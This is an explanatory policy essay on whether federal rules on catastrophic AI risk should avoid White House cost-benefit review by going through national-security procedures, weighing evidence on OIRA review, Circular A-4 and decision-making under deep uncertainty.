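# Should rules on catastrophic AI risk bypass cost-benefit review through national-security procedures?

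## How federal rules are reviewed and what a national-security bypass would mean

Federal agencies write much of the law that binds American companies, using powers Congress gives them by statute. Since 1981, presidents of both parties have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their most important rules and to send the drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review before publication. OIRA is part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also publishes Circular A-4, the manual for the cost-benefit analysis.

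Rules on military and foreign affairs have long been exempt from this system. Some people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence want AI rules to be exempt too. They argue that cost-benefit analysis needs a probability for such a catastrophe, which nobody can reliably estimate, whereas security officials plan for the worst case and don't need one. Their proposal amounts to a national-security bypass, which means issuing a binding requirement on security or foreign-affairs grounds through a legal route that avoids OIRA review, public comment or both.

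Suppose Congress has given the Commerce Department power over frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. The department wants a rule requiring every developer to test such a model for dangerous abilities and secure it against theft before releasing it.

### The ordinary route

The department would follow Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993 and later presidents have amended but kept. Its officials would first identify the problem and consider alternatives to the rule, including doing nothing. For the AI rule, the problem is probably that developers have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on people who neither built nor bought the model. The alternatives might include making developers liable for damage, or requiring them to publish test results without requiring them to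 pass the tests.

The department then tells OIRA that the rule is coming. A rule counts as "significant" if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, materially harm a sector or public safety, clash with another agency's work, alter the budgetary effect of grants or entitlements, or raise novel legal or policy issues. The AI rule would qualify on novelty alone. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), by Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, gives the office ten business days to decide whether a rule is significant or to ask for more information.

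The department next prepares a regulatory impact analysis, which compares the rule's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. Officials measure both against a baseline, their best forecast of the world without the rule. Developers already test their models to some extent, so the department credits the rule only with what it adds. The costs include testers' salaries, computing time, security equipment and whatever the public loses when a useful model is released some weeks late. The benefits are the catastrophes avoided. To count them, the department must estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without the rule, and the dispute over bypassing review is largely about those two estimates.

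Executive Order 12866 leaves some room for rules whose effects are hard to quantify. Agencies must quantify benefits and costs only "to the extent feasible", and the order also counts effects that officials can describe but cannot price. An agency may adopt a rule on a "reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". Circular A-4 is more demanding for the largest rules. Clark explains that it formally applies once a rule's effects may pass $100 million a year. Above $1 billion, it requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, which in practice usually means probability distributions for the main unknowns. An ambitious AI rule would therefore face the strictest requirement for probabilities in an area where they are hardest to estimate.

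OIRA has 90 days to review the draft. The OMB director can add 30 days once, and the department's head can ask for longer. OIRA circulates the text to other departments, which for this rule would surely include Defense. It can clear the draft with or without changes, or return it with a written explanation. If OIRA and the department cannot agree, the President or Vice President decides. The department may not publish the rule until OIRA finishes or the review period ends, and afterwards must disclose which changes OIRA suggested.

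Once OIRA clears the proposal, the department publishes it for public comment, in most cases for at least 60 days. The department then answers the comments, revises the rule and sends the final version back to OIRA for another review. Two full reviews and one comment period come to 240 days, not counting the months spent drafting the rule and answering comments. For a technology that changes within months, this delay is a serious objection to the ordinary process, but the objection is about speed, not probabilities. The order also provides a faster process for emergencies, in which an agency notifies OIRA as soon as it can and completes as much of the analysis as is practicable.

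Finally, a developer sues. It can argue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, that the department reasoned badly, but it cannot challenge poor or missing OIRA review because the order creates no right enforceable in court. John Graham and Paul Noe, who ran and advised OIRA between 2001 and 2006, collect the case law in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026). In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good". In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a fishing rule because its slight benefits bore no rational relation to its financial and privacy costs, and in 2026 a Texas court threw out a merger-notification rule on similar grounds.

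Graham and Noe go further, arguing that *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, makes cost-benefit analysis a practical necessity for almost any rule that has to survive in court. They acknowledge that they may be biased as former OIRA officials. Their argument also calls for caution because the four most recent lower-court rulings they cite against agencies all come from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, or from Texas trial courts beneath it. Still, a company challenging a national rule can often arrange to sue there, and *Michigan* binds every court. If a department avoided OIRA review and then skipped the analysis, a judge could easily strike down its rule.

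### Which Circular A-4 applies

The 2003 version of the circular is in force, but articles on AI regulation sometimes cite the 2023 revision by mistake. OMB issued the original on September 17, 2003, and OMB (2023) announced a revision that superseded and rescinded it. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, in section 6(b) of the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so on February 12 with memorandum M-25-15. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, contains no later one on the circular.

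The version of Circular A-4 that applies affects how analysts value the benefits of an AI rule. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 revision set the default discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts shrink future gains and losses, at 2%. It also recommended a global point of view and allowed agencies to give more weight to effects on poorer people. Under the restored 2003 text, analysts use 3% and 7%. A loss of $1 trillion thirty years from now counts as about $552 billion today at 2%, $412 billion at 3% and $131 billion at 7%. The rate matters much less if the danger is expected within five years. The geographic scope may matter more. Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately, but a runaway AI system or an engineered pandemic would do most of its damage abroad.

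### Three kinds of bypass

People use "bypass" for three different legal moves, each of which removes a different part of the route.

One form of bypass is exemption from OIRA review. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, excludes from its definition of a rule those that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", except procurement rules and "regulations involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services". The exclusion does not use the phrase "national security", although the 2025 deregulation order explicitly exempts rules on national security and homeland security from its cap on regulatory costs. Readers can easily read the 2025 order's wider wording into the 1993 order. When President Trump amended the 1993 order in February 2025 to bring independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission under OIRA, he left the exclusion unchanged,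 as the current text of the White House's *Executive Order 12866* confirms.

The hypothetical testing rule fits this exclusion badly, because a duty to test a chatbot before selling it to customers in Ohio is hard to describe as a military or foreign-affairs function. If the department instead restricted the model's export, the rule would still face review, since the exclusion does not cover rules on non-defence exports. But the White House can skip OIRA review without the exclusion, with little more than the President's consent. The OIRA administrator can exempt any category of rules or waive review of a single rule, and nobody can sue over the waiver because the order is not enforceable in court.

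The duty to invite public comment is separate because it comes from a statute. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act has its own exemption for military and foreign-affairs functions, and another for cases where an agency has good cause to skip the usual steps. Courts enforce these limits, so a developer could ask a judge to void a rule that the department issued without comment and without a valid ground. An export rule on AI chips can skip public comment and still go through White House review, including impact analysis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from the comment requirement and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, but Executive Order 12866 still sends export rules on non-defence goods to OIRA.

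The last kind is an order to a single company. Executive Order 12866 covers only statements of "general applicability", so it does not cover an instruction to one firm. The standard tool comes from export control. It is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department notifies one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. The government also used export control to act on frontier models in June 2026. An is-informed letter can take effect immediately, with no draft, comment or impact analysis. But Clark writes that review can extend to other substantive actions with general effect, which might, at least on paper, include identical letters to every frontier developer in the country.

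An agency can still analyse costs under any of these moves. An exemption only removes the duty to do so, and the department remains free to do the same work and publish it or keep it classified. Even where a statute prevents an agency from basing its decision on costs and benefits, Clark's guidance generally still requires the agency to present them. A bypass also gives an agency no new powers. If Congress has never authorised the Commerce Department to make developers test their models, calling the rule a security measure does not provide that authority.

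### The argument for a bypass

The case for bypassing ordinary review rests on a few terms that people often use loosely. Risk, in the economist's narrow sense, covers situations where people know the probabilities well enough to calculate with them. An insurer with decades of records, for example, can price next year's fire insurance. Under deep uncertainty, people can describe the outcomes but cannot give reliable probabilities. No record exists from which to calculate the chance that a model nobody has trained yet will escape its developer's control. Tail risk is the chance of losses far larger than the typical ones. For example, floods may damage a few cellars in a river town in most years but destroy the whole town in a rare year.

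Deep uncertainty and tail risk often occur together, but either can occur alone. A lottery company can know the exact odds of a payout that would ruin it. A new food label may change what shoppers buy in ways no one can predict, but none of the possible outcomes is terrible. AI catastrophe is said to involve both deep uncertainty and tail risk, and also to have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls so slowly as the losses grow that these losses can account for most of the average loss.

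With those terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Catastrophic AI risk is deeply uncertain and fat-tailed.
2. Cost-benefit methods handle such risks badly.
3. Worst-case reasoning handles them better.
4. National-security procedures supply worst-case reasoning.
5. What the public gains by using those procedures outweighs what it loses in comparison of alternatives, outside scrutiny and correction of mistakes.

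Therefore, the government should make its rules on catastrophic AI risk through national-security procedures.

Many people assert something close to premise 1. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). This describes how bad things could get, but premise 1 also needs a claim about how much anyone can know about the odds. Worrying about catastrophe also doesn't by itself commit anyone to the rest of the argument. The signatories mention national security, but they ask Congress for mandatory standards and independent audits, not an exemption from cost-benefit review.

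Some people who study regulation support premise 2. *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, calls unquantifiable probabilities a "major blind spot" of cost-benefit analysis, gives climate tipping points as the example, and describes OMB's guidance on them since 2003 as vague. The post predates the 2023 revision, but the 2003 guidance is in force again, so the complaint still applies. The post gives less support to premise 3. It says decision science has moved past OMB's guidance but has not reached a consensus on uncertain catastrophes, and a regulator who accepts this could just as well ask for better guidance. Premise 3 needs an argument for some worst-case rule, such as maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

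Premises 1 to 3 are about method, meaning how to reason about this kind of danger. Premises 4 and 5 are about procedure, meaning which officials make the rule and who can see and challenge their reasons. Disputants tend to conflate the two, and the argument is weakest in the step from method to procedure. Someone can accept the first three premises and still want OIRA to review the AI rule, under a rewritten Circular A-4 that tells agencies to look hard at the worst case. It is also possible to think cost-benefit analysis is adequate for AI but favour a bypass because the relevant evidence is secret or because 240 days is too long. Premise 4 is a claim about what security officials actually do, so the record of past security rules is evidence for or against it. Premise 5 is an odd premise for a critic of cost-benefit analysis to rely on, since it is itself a judgement that the benefits of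 a procedure exceed its costs.

### The law in December 2026

No binding federal rule yet requires a developer to make a frontier model safe before releasing it. AI companies have made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company can break such commitments without violating any rule, an objection that ARI and its co-signers raised about the industry's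 earlier commitments two weeks before the accord.

On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three major proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to standards that the government sets. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months.
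- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which in the view of Hashim and colleagues would put the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed *The FRONTIER Act*, which would establish federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the original version combined transparency duties, audits, incident reporting and an emergency power with preemption of some state laws. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

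It is less clear whether any of the three bills contains a cost-benefit clause or a procedural exemption. Hashim and colleagues mention neither, but a news comparison could easily omit such clauses, so their silence is weak evidence. The Commerce Department is an ordinary executive agency, so without an exemption it would have to send any significant general safety standards it wrote under the SAFE AI Act to OIRA with an impact analysis and open them to public comment. A decision to refuse one model a licence under the MONITOR Act, or to halt one developer under the SAFE AI Act, would be an order to a single company and would need neither OIRA review nor public comment. The strongest powers in these bills would therefore already operate outside cost-benefit review, even if the government did not invoke national security.

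## What cost-benefit review supplies and how well it works

The last premise of the bypass argument depends on how much the public would lose by giving up ordinary review, and so on how well review works now. Review is meant to make agencies compare alternatives, quantify trade-offs, show their reasoning to the public and correct their mistakes. But agencies often don't assign a monetary value to a rule's benefits, and they rarely check whether their forecasts came true.

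### Comparing alternatives

Circular A-4 normally calls for an agency to include a stricter and a looser version of the rule among the alternatives it compares. Analysts report the added costs and benefits of each increase in strictness, because a rule can look worthwhile as a whole even if its most expensive provision achieves almost nothing.

The Commerce Department's hypothetical AI testing rule could take at least three forms. A compute threshold would require full safety tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A capability threshold would require them only for models that show signs of dangerous ability in a cheaper screening test. A reporting duty would let developers choose their own tests but require them to publish the results.

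An example with invented figures shows what the comparison adds. Suppose developers release 100 advanced models a year, and 12 of them could help someone do serious damage. Of the 100, 40 are above the compute threshold, including 10 of the 12 dangerous ones. A full test costs $5 million, a screening test $500,000 and a report $100,000. Screening produces no false positives, but it may miss a dangerous model.

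| Version of the rule | Yearly cost | Dangerous models that get a full test |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | $200 million | 10 of 12 |
| Capability threshold, if screening misses nothing | $110 million | 12 of 12 |
| Capability threshold, if screening misses a third | $90 million | 8 of 12 |
| Reporting duty | $10 million | Up to the developers |

If screening works perfectly, the capability threshold costs less and catches more. If screening misses more than two of the 12, the compute threshold catches more. The choice depends heavily on the miss rate, which the department could estimate by running full tests on a sample of the models that passed screening. The department could learn all this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but it would need that estimate, or some substitute, to decide whether either threshold is worth the extra $80 million to $190 million a year compared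 with a reporting duty.

Cost-benefit analysis is only useful if officials do it before they settle on a rule, and critics say they often do it afterwards. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008) and concluded that economic analysis had not had much impact. In *Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (2012), Jerry Ellig, Patrick McLaughlin and John Morrall wrote that analysis rarely if ever dictates an agency's decision, but occasionally affects an important part of it and more often affects something smaller.

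Ellig and colleagues also scored the analyses behind economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2010. Quality varied widely but was generally low. Agencies closest to a president's priorities tended to produce worse analyses, probably because they can get their rules through without good ones. If so, a White House that badly wanted an AI rule might get a poor analysis of it.

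Still, the system was not designed for analysis to dictate decisions. Dudley (2025), a former head of OIRA, writes in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that analysis should inform officials, who must also weigh the law, politics, fairness and practicality. Analysis that has only a small effect on a rule can also be worth a lot of money. In the invented example, an analysis that only moved the department from the compute threshold to a reliable capability threshold would save $90 million a year.

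### Putting numbers on trade-offs

Under Circular A-4, analysts should express effects in dollars where they can. Where they can't, they should give other quantities, such as the number of infections a rule would prevent, and describe whatever remains in words. For the AI rule, the department would have to estimate what a month's delay would cost the people who would have used the model. A developer may call the delay ruinous and a safety campaigner may treat it as having no cost, and a published estimate would give both a specific figure to dispute.

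Agencies often fail to put a dollar value on a rule's benefits. OMB's latest *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) covers 58 major rules that executive agencies issued in fiscal year 2023. Agencies put a dollar value on both costs and benefits for 19 of them, on costs alone for ten and on benefits alone for one. Most of the remaining 28 moved money through programmes such as Medicare and student grants, for which analysts estimate transfers instead, so 19 out of 30 is probably a fairer measure of how often agencies value both than 19 out of 58.

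Agencies have estimated both costs and benefits for a growing share of major rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025) shows that they did so for eight of 96 rules in 2021, 14 of 62 in 2022 and 19 of 58 in 2023, although pandemic rules inflated the earlier totals. The pandemic less easily explains why agencies that estimate only one of the two usually estimate costs. OMB (2024) counted 58 rules from fiscal years 2020 to 2022 with estimates of costs alone and three with estimates of benefits alone, and adding the 2023 figures brings the totals to 68 and four.

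The AI rule would probably join the 68. The department could price the tests within a few weeks, but would struggle to price a catastrophe that might never happen. Its analysis would then give a dollar figure for the costs and a few paragraphs about the benefits. OMB warns that effects without a dollar value may still be important for the decision, and names foreign-affairs effects and personal privacy as long-standing difficulties. Because analysts of homeland-security rules can't count attacks that never happen, they have often used break-even analysis, which calculates how much a rule must reduce risk for its benefits to equal its costs.

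When agencies do produce numbers, they are often wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) looked for environmental and workplace-safety rules that had both a detailed cost forecast from a competent agency and a detailed cost estimate made after the rule took effect. They searched the literature, asked more than 50 experts and found 25 such rules: 18 federal, four Californian and three foreign. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it, or within the agency's own margin of error.

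Six years later, OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* applied the 25% standard to both the benefits and the costs of 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996. It also compared each rule's predicted ratio of benefits to costs with the later ratio. If the predicted ratio was too high, the rule produced less benefit per dollar of cost than the agency had expected.

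| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 25 rules (Harrington and colleagues) | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution or other harm removed, 25 rules (Harrington and colleagues) | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Cost, 47 rules (OMB) | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefit, 47 rules (OMB) | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs, 47 rules (OMB) | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

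Agencies overestimate costs more often than they underestimate them, which is evidence against the suspicion that regulators understate costs to get their rules approved. One reason is that analysts usually ignore future inventions. When US officials forecast the cost of phasing out ozone-damaging refrigerants, they did not expect manufacturers to switch car air conditioners to a compound that nobody could yet produce commercially. The scrubbers that remove sulphur from power plant smoke also worked better and broke down less often than analysts had assumed.

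Some rules also cost less than expected because companies didn't fully comply, and Harrington and colleagues point out that the benefits of those rules fell short too. The federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies overestimated total costs but got the cost per unit about right on average, so they were better at predicting what it would cost to remove a ton of pollution than how many tons their rules would remove.

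The benefit forecasts in OMB's sample were less accurate than they appear in the table. Twelve of the 18 accurate ones were for pesticide bans, where the benefit measured was less use of the pesticide, which a ban delivers by definition. Excluding those 12, agencies overestimated benefits in 19 of the remaining 27 rules that OMB could check. The government overestimated the benefits of a third brake light on cars by a factor of eight and underestimated its cost by half, though the light was still well worth its cost. It overestimated the cost of banning one strawberry pesticide by a factor of 24.

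In 15 of the 47 cases, OMB lacked a later figure for either costs or benefits and assumed that the original forecast had been accurate. The assumption made little difference, since agencies were too optimistic about the benefit-cost ratio in 15 of the other 32 cases, the same 47% as in the full sample. A later series of reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found a weaker tendency toward optimism. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regulators overestimated benefits by at least 25% in ten of 22 cases, got six about right and underestimated six.

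None of these samples is random, because researchers study the rules for which they can get data, and hardly any of the rules dealt with rare catastrophes. The nearest comparison is a 1988 rule that required nuclear power stations to prepare for a complete loss of power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated the benefit at about 1.2 times its original forecast. No meltdown had tested that forecast, so the commission was comparing one calculation of risk with another. An AI regulator would probably have to do the same.

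The record suggests that the department would overestimate both the cost of testing under the AI rule, since testing methods would improve, and the amount of danger the tests removed. If its estimates were off by a factor of two or three, its analysts could still tell a $10 million reporting duty from a $200 million compute threshold, but they could easily miss the difference between the two thresholds.

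### Showing the reasoning to outsiders

Under Circular A-4, an agency has to set out its data, methods and assumptions clearly enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the results. For example, the department would have to publish the miss rate it had assumed for the screening test. Biologists and security researchers could then argue during the comment period that the figure was too low, even if the department kept the test questions secret.

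Outsiders do find mistakes this way. When the first Trump administration published an analysis to support weaker emissions standards for cars, economists noticed that one of its calculations implied people would want fewer cars if cars became cheaper. Comments also change rules. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that agencies had changed the text of 31 of the 51 rules it examined, most often because of public comments.

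Many public comments don't guarantee close scrutiny. OMB received 4,492 comments on its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, but only 185 were both unique and substantive, according to a count cited in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson 2025). Robinson, who has worked on regulatory analyses for more than 40 years, adds that they are usually dense and hard to follow, even for people with long experience writing them.

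Cost estimates also get uneven scrutiny. Companies know their own costs and complain when an agency's estimate is too low, but have little reason to speak up when it is too high. Harrington and colleagues list this as one reason why cost forecasts tend to be too high. The problem would be worse for the AI rule because a handful of developers hold most of the information about what testing costs and what their unreleased models can do, so a university researcher could challenge the department's reasoning but probably not its figures.

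OIRA's part in the process has been harder to see. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* describes persistent complaints, under presidents of both parties, that companies can influence a draft through OIRA without the public knowing. In the 1980s OIRA did not have to disclose its comments on a draft. The 1993 order changed that, so the public could at least compare drafts of the AI rule from before and after the review.

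### Correcting mistakes

Review can catch a mistake before a rule takes effect, when OIRA and other departments read the draft, or afterwards, when someone compares the forecast with what happened.

OIRA changes most drafts and almost never formally rejects one. The yearly counts in Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* total 4,309 completed reviews from 2017 to 2025. OIRA returned none of those drafts to an agency for reconsideration. Agencies withdrew 359 drafts, or 8%, but 168 of these withdrawals came in the three Januaries when a new president took office. In 2024, a year without a change of president, agencies withdrew 16 of 554 drafts, and OIRA cleared 486 with changes.

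The 88% change rate counts a new sentence in the introduction the same as a new threshold, so it doesn't by itself show close supervision. In 2003, GAO examined the changes themselves and found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third of 85 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most often, OIRA affected the explanatory text that precedes a rule, which can matter in court but doesn't alter what companies have to do. The Ballotpedia figures also don't show how often agencies weakened or abandoned rules before submitting them because they expected objections.

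Agencies do far less checking after a rule takes effect. Circular A-4 mainly covers forecasting, and the instruction to review rules afterward comes from executive orders. By 2005, OMB had reviewed 190 major rules that each affected companies or state and local governments by more than $100 million a year. To its knowledge, most had never been analyzed after the fact, and no general law or order required agencies to validate their estimates. Twenty years later, OMB was still reporting forecasts and encouraging agencies to design rules that could be evaluated.

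Agencies have reasons to avoid retrospective studies, which take money and staff from new work and may embarrass the agency that pays for them. Separating a rule's effect from everything else that changed is also difficult. But when agencies do look again, they sometimes learn a lot. In 1986, US officials overestimated the cost of phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals, and two years later they produced a more accurate figure. The workplace-safety agency dropped its limits on cotton dust outside the textile industry after deciding that the dust posed no significant risk there.

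For the AI rule, no one could count the catastrophes that testing had prevented. The department could still record how much each test cost, how many days it delayed a release, how many models failed, and how many proved dangerous after passing. If it wrote those measurements and a review date into the rule, it would do more than most agencies do. A bypass would deprive the public of little after-the-fact checking, because agencies do so little of it now.

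### The case for review despite its faults

Critics of cost-benefit review have plenty of evidence that agencies do it badly. Robinson writes that agencies often ignore Circular A-4's requirements, possibly because of too little time, missing data, poor training, weak enforcement by OMB or fear of undermining the administration's preferred policy. She does not know which reason matters most. If it is poor training, better-trained analysts would help. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, takes that view, calling the 2003 text useful but arguing that agencies need more capacity for analysis. But training would achieve little if officials avoid analysis that might embarrass the White House.

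Some evidence supports the political explanation. On October 21, 2025, OIRA issued a memorandum on speeding up its review of deregulatory actions, the law firm Sidley reported in *OMB’s Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025). Rules that the president favoured would get through faster than other rules. The Biden administration faced a similar charge from Dudley, who accused it of drafting parts of its 2023 circular to steer analyses towards its own preferences.

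Defenders reply that review is useful even when the calculations are poor. Graham and Noe argue that an agency devoted to one mission can develop "tunnel vision", pursuing its goal until it does more harm than good. OIRA, they say, sees drafts from the whole government and can settle disputes between departments. They name AI as a field that will need such coordination. The Commerce Department might not realise, for instance, that its biology test would hold back models that health agencies wanted for vaccine research. Other White House offices also coordinate policy, but Graham and Noe note that OIRA has a substantial career staff who stay on when presidents change.

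Graham and Noe's other main claim is that review helps rules survive. This is plausible in court, since judges have ruled against agencies that failed to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs. Graham and Noe can also point to a water-pollution rule whose cost-benefit approach they helped the Environmental Protection Agency design, and which the Supreme Court upheld in *Entergy* (2009). They are less convincing about Congress, which can vote to cancel recent rules however well they were analysed, and tends to do so when a new president's party controls both houses.

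Neither side has measured how much better or worse rules would be without review, and there is no obvious way to do so. The evidence suggests that review regularly improves the explanation of a rule, sometimes improves the rule itself, and gives outsiders a set of assumptions to challenge.

### Whether the analysis could stop an AI rule

Advocates of a bypass worry that a rule on catastrophic risk would fail its cost-benefit test. In 2024 a researcher traced a hypothetical frontier AI rule from the agency through OIRA and the courts, and tentatively concluded that neither OIRA nor a judge was likely to stop such a rule because of its cost-benefit analysis.

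A determined White House usually gets the rule it wants from OIRA, regardless of the analysis. Most analyses are also too superficial to show that a rule should be weaker, so OIRA has little basis for objecting. But OIRA commonly adjusts the strictness of narrow technical rules that have detailed analyses. The AI testing rule might well be one of these, since so much depends on where the department sets a numerical threshold. About 30% of the rules that companies and others challenge in court fail, but few of those cases are decided on the substance of the cost-benefit analysis. The researcher could not judge whether an agency might back down before OIRA saw a draft.

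The author acknowledged that these conclusions were uncertain. Most relied on reading or talking to between two and four people, and a few relied on one. They are at least consistent with the findings of Hahn and Tetlock and with OIRA's low rate of returns. If they are right, cost-benefit analysis seldom stops or changes a rule, which weakens both sides of the argument over a bypass. The government has less reason to avoid the analysis and would lose less by skipping it.

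Most changes since 2024 have made the ordinary route harder. The researcher finished just before the *Loper Bright* ruling, and lower courts have since struck down more rules over weak cost-benefit reasoning. President Trump's 2025 deregulation order also limits regulatory costs separately from the cost-benefit test. It requires agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one and to keep the total added cost of new rules "significantly less than zero", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026).

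Agencies responded by issuing very few rules. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory actions in the administration's first eight months. The GW Regulatory Studies Center asks whether the savings agencies reported came from real deregulation or from housekeeping, but that doubt doesn't affect the count of five regulatory actions.

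This limit takes no account of benefits. Even if the department could prove that its testing rule would save far more than it cost, it would still have to offset the rule's annual cost of $110 million or $200 million with savings elsewhere. National-security rules are exempt from the limit, so even officials who had no objection to cost-benefit analysis would have a reason to call the AI rule a security measure.

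## Whether deep uncertainty defeats cost-benefit analysis

Premise 2, that cost-benefit methods handle catastrophic AI risk badly, has two parts. The first is the claim that nobody can supply the probabilities the methods need. The second is the problem of fat tails, which cause trouble even when the probabilities are known.

### Events with no calculable probability

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes gave examples in 1937. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather was only moderately so. His uncertain cases included the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote of such matters, and he thought there was no scientific basis for putting even a rough number on them.

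People have to act even under deep uncertainty. Keynes wrote that they do so by assuming the future will resemble the present, trusting that current prices already reflect what is coming, or copying everyone else. He expected all three habits to fail when it mattered. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the first habit to AI, writing that people may assume it won't produce horrific harm because past inventions did not.

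Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, gives several reasons why the probability of an event might be unknown. The event may be new or unrepeatable, the parts of a system may interact in ways no one can foresee, or the causes may be too numerous to trace. All of these reasons plausibly apply to an AI catastrophe.

### The betting argument

Many economists deny that Knight's distinction means anything. They follow the statistician Leonard Savage, who treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by their choices. Milton Friedman agreed, writing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of commuters who say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but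 who still take the train to work. They must therefore think the chance is negligible.

The Dutch book argument goes further and is meant to show that a person who won't reason in probabilities is irrational. Suppose a bookmaker offers an official two tickets. One pays $100 if thieves steal a frontier model from its developer next year, and the other pays $100 if they don't. The official distrusts probabilities, so she goes by feel and names $30 as a fair price for the theft ticket and $80 for the no-theft ticket. She will buy or sell at those prices. The bookmaker sells her both for $110. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she gets back $100 and loses $10 whether or not the theft happens.

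If she had named $30 and $60, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $90 and collected $100. She avoids a certain loss only if her two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of theft and no theft add up to 100%. For the same reason, her prices for more complicated sets of tickets must follow the other rules of probability.

But the argument only works if she names a single price at which she would both buy and sell. Suppose she will pay at most $10 for the theft ticket and won't sell one for less than $60. To be consistent, she will pay at most $40 for the no-theft ticket and won't sell one for less than $90. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets receives $50 and pays out $100. One who buys both from her spends $150 to collect $100. No combination of bets guarantees her a loss, yet her prices show only that she puts the chance of theft somewhere between 10% and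 60%. The betting argument is a good reason to avoid inconsistent numbers, but she can avoid them without settling on one exact number.

### Pure and bounded uncertainty

Sunstein accepts that an observer can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, even a dog's, but he argues that a probability inferred this way may still be a poor reason to act. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but no sensible person would base a decision on it. Sunstein likewise sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

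Analysts who don't know the probabilities can treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and a simple example supports him. An analyst who lists two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, gets a 50% chance of catastrophe. If she then splits catastrophe into one caused by terrorists and one caused by a runaway model, the total chance of catastrophe rises to 67%, although she has learned nothing.

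Sunstein proposes distinguishing pure uncertainty, in which people cannot give even a range for the probability, from bounded uncertainty, in which they know only that it lies within a certain range. The two differ by degree. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is nearly ordinary risk, while one known only to lie between 1% and 99% is nearly pure uncertainty.

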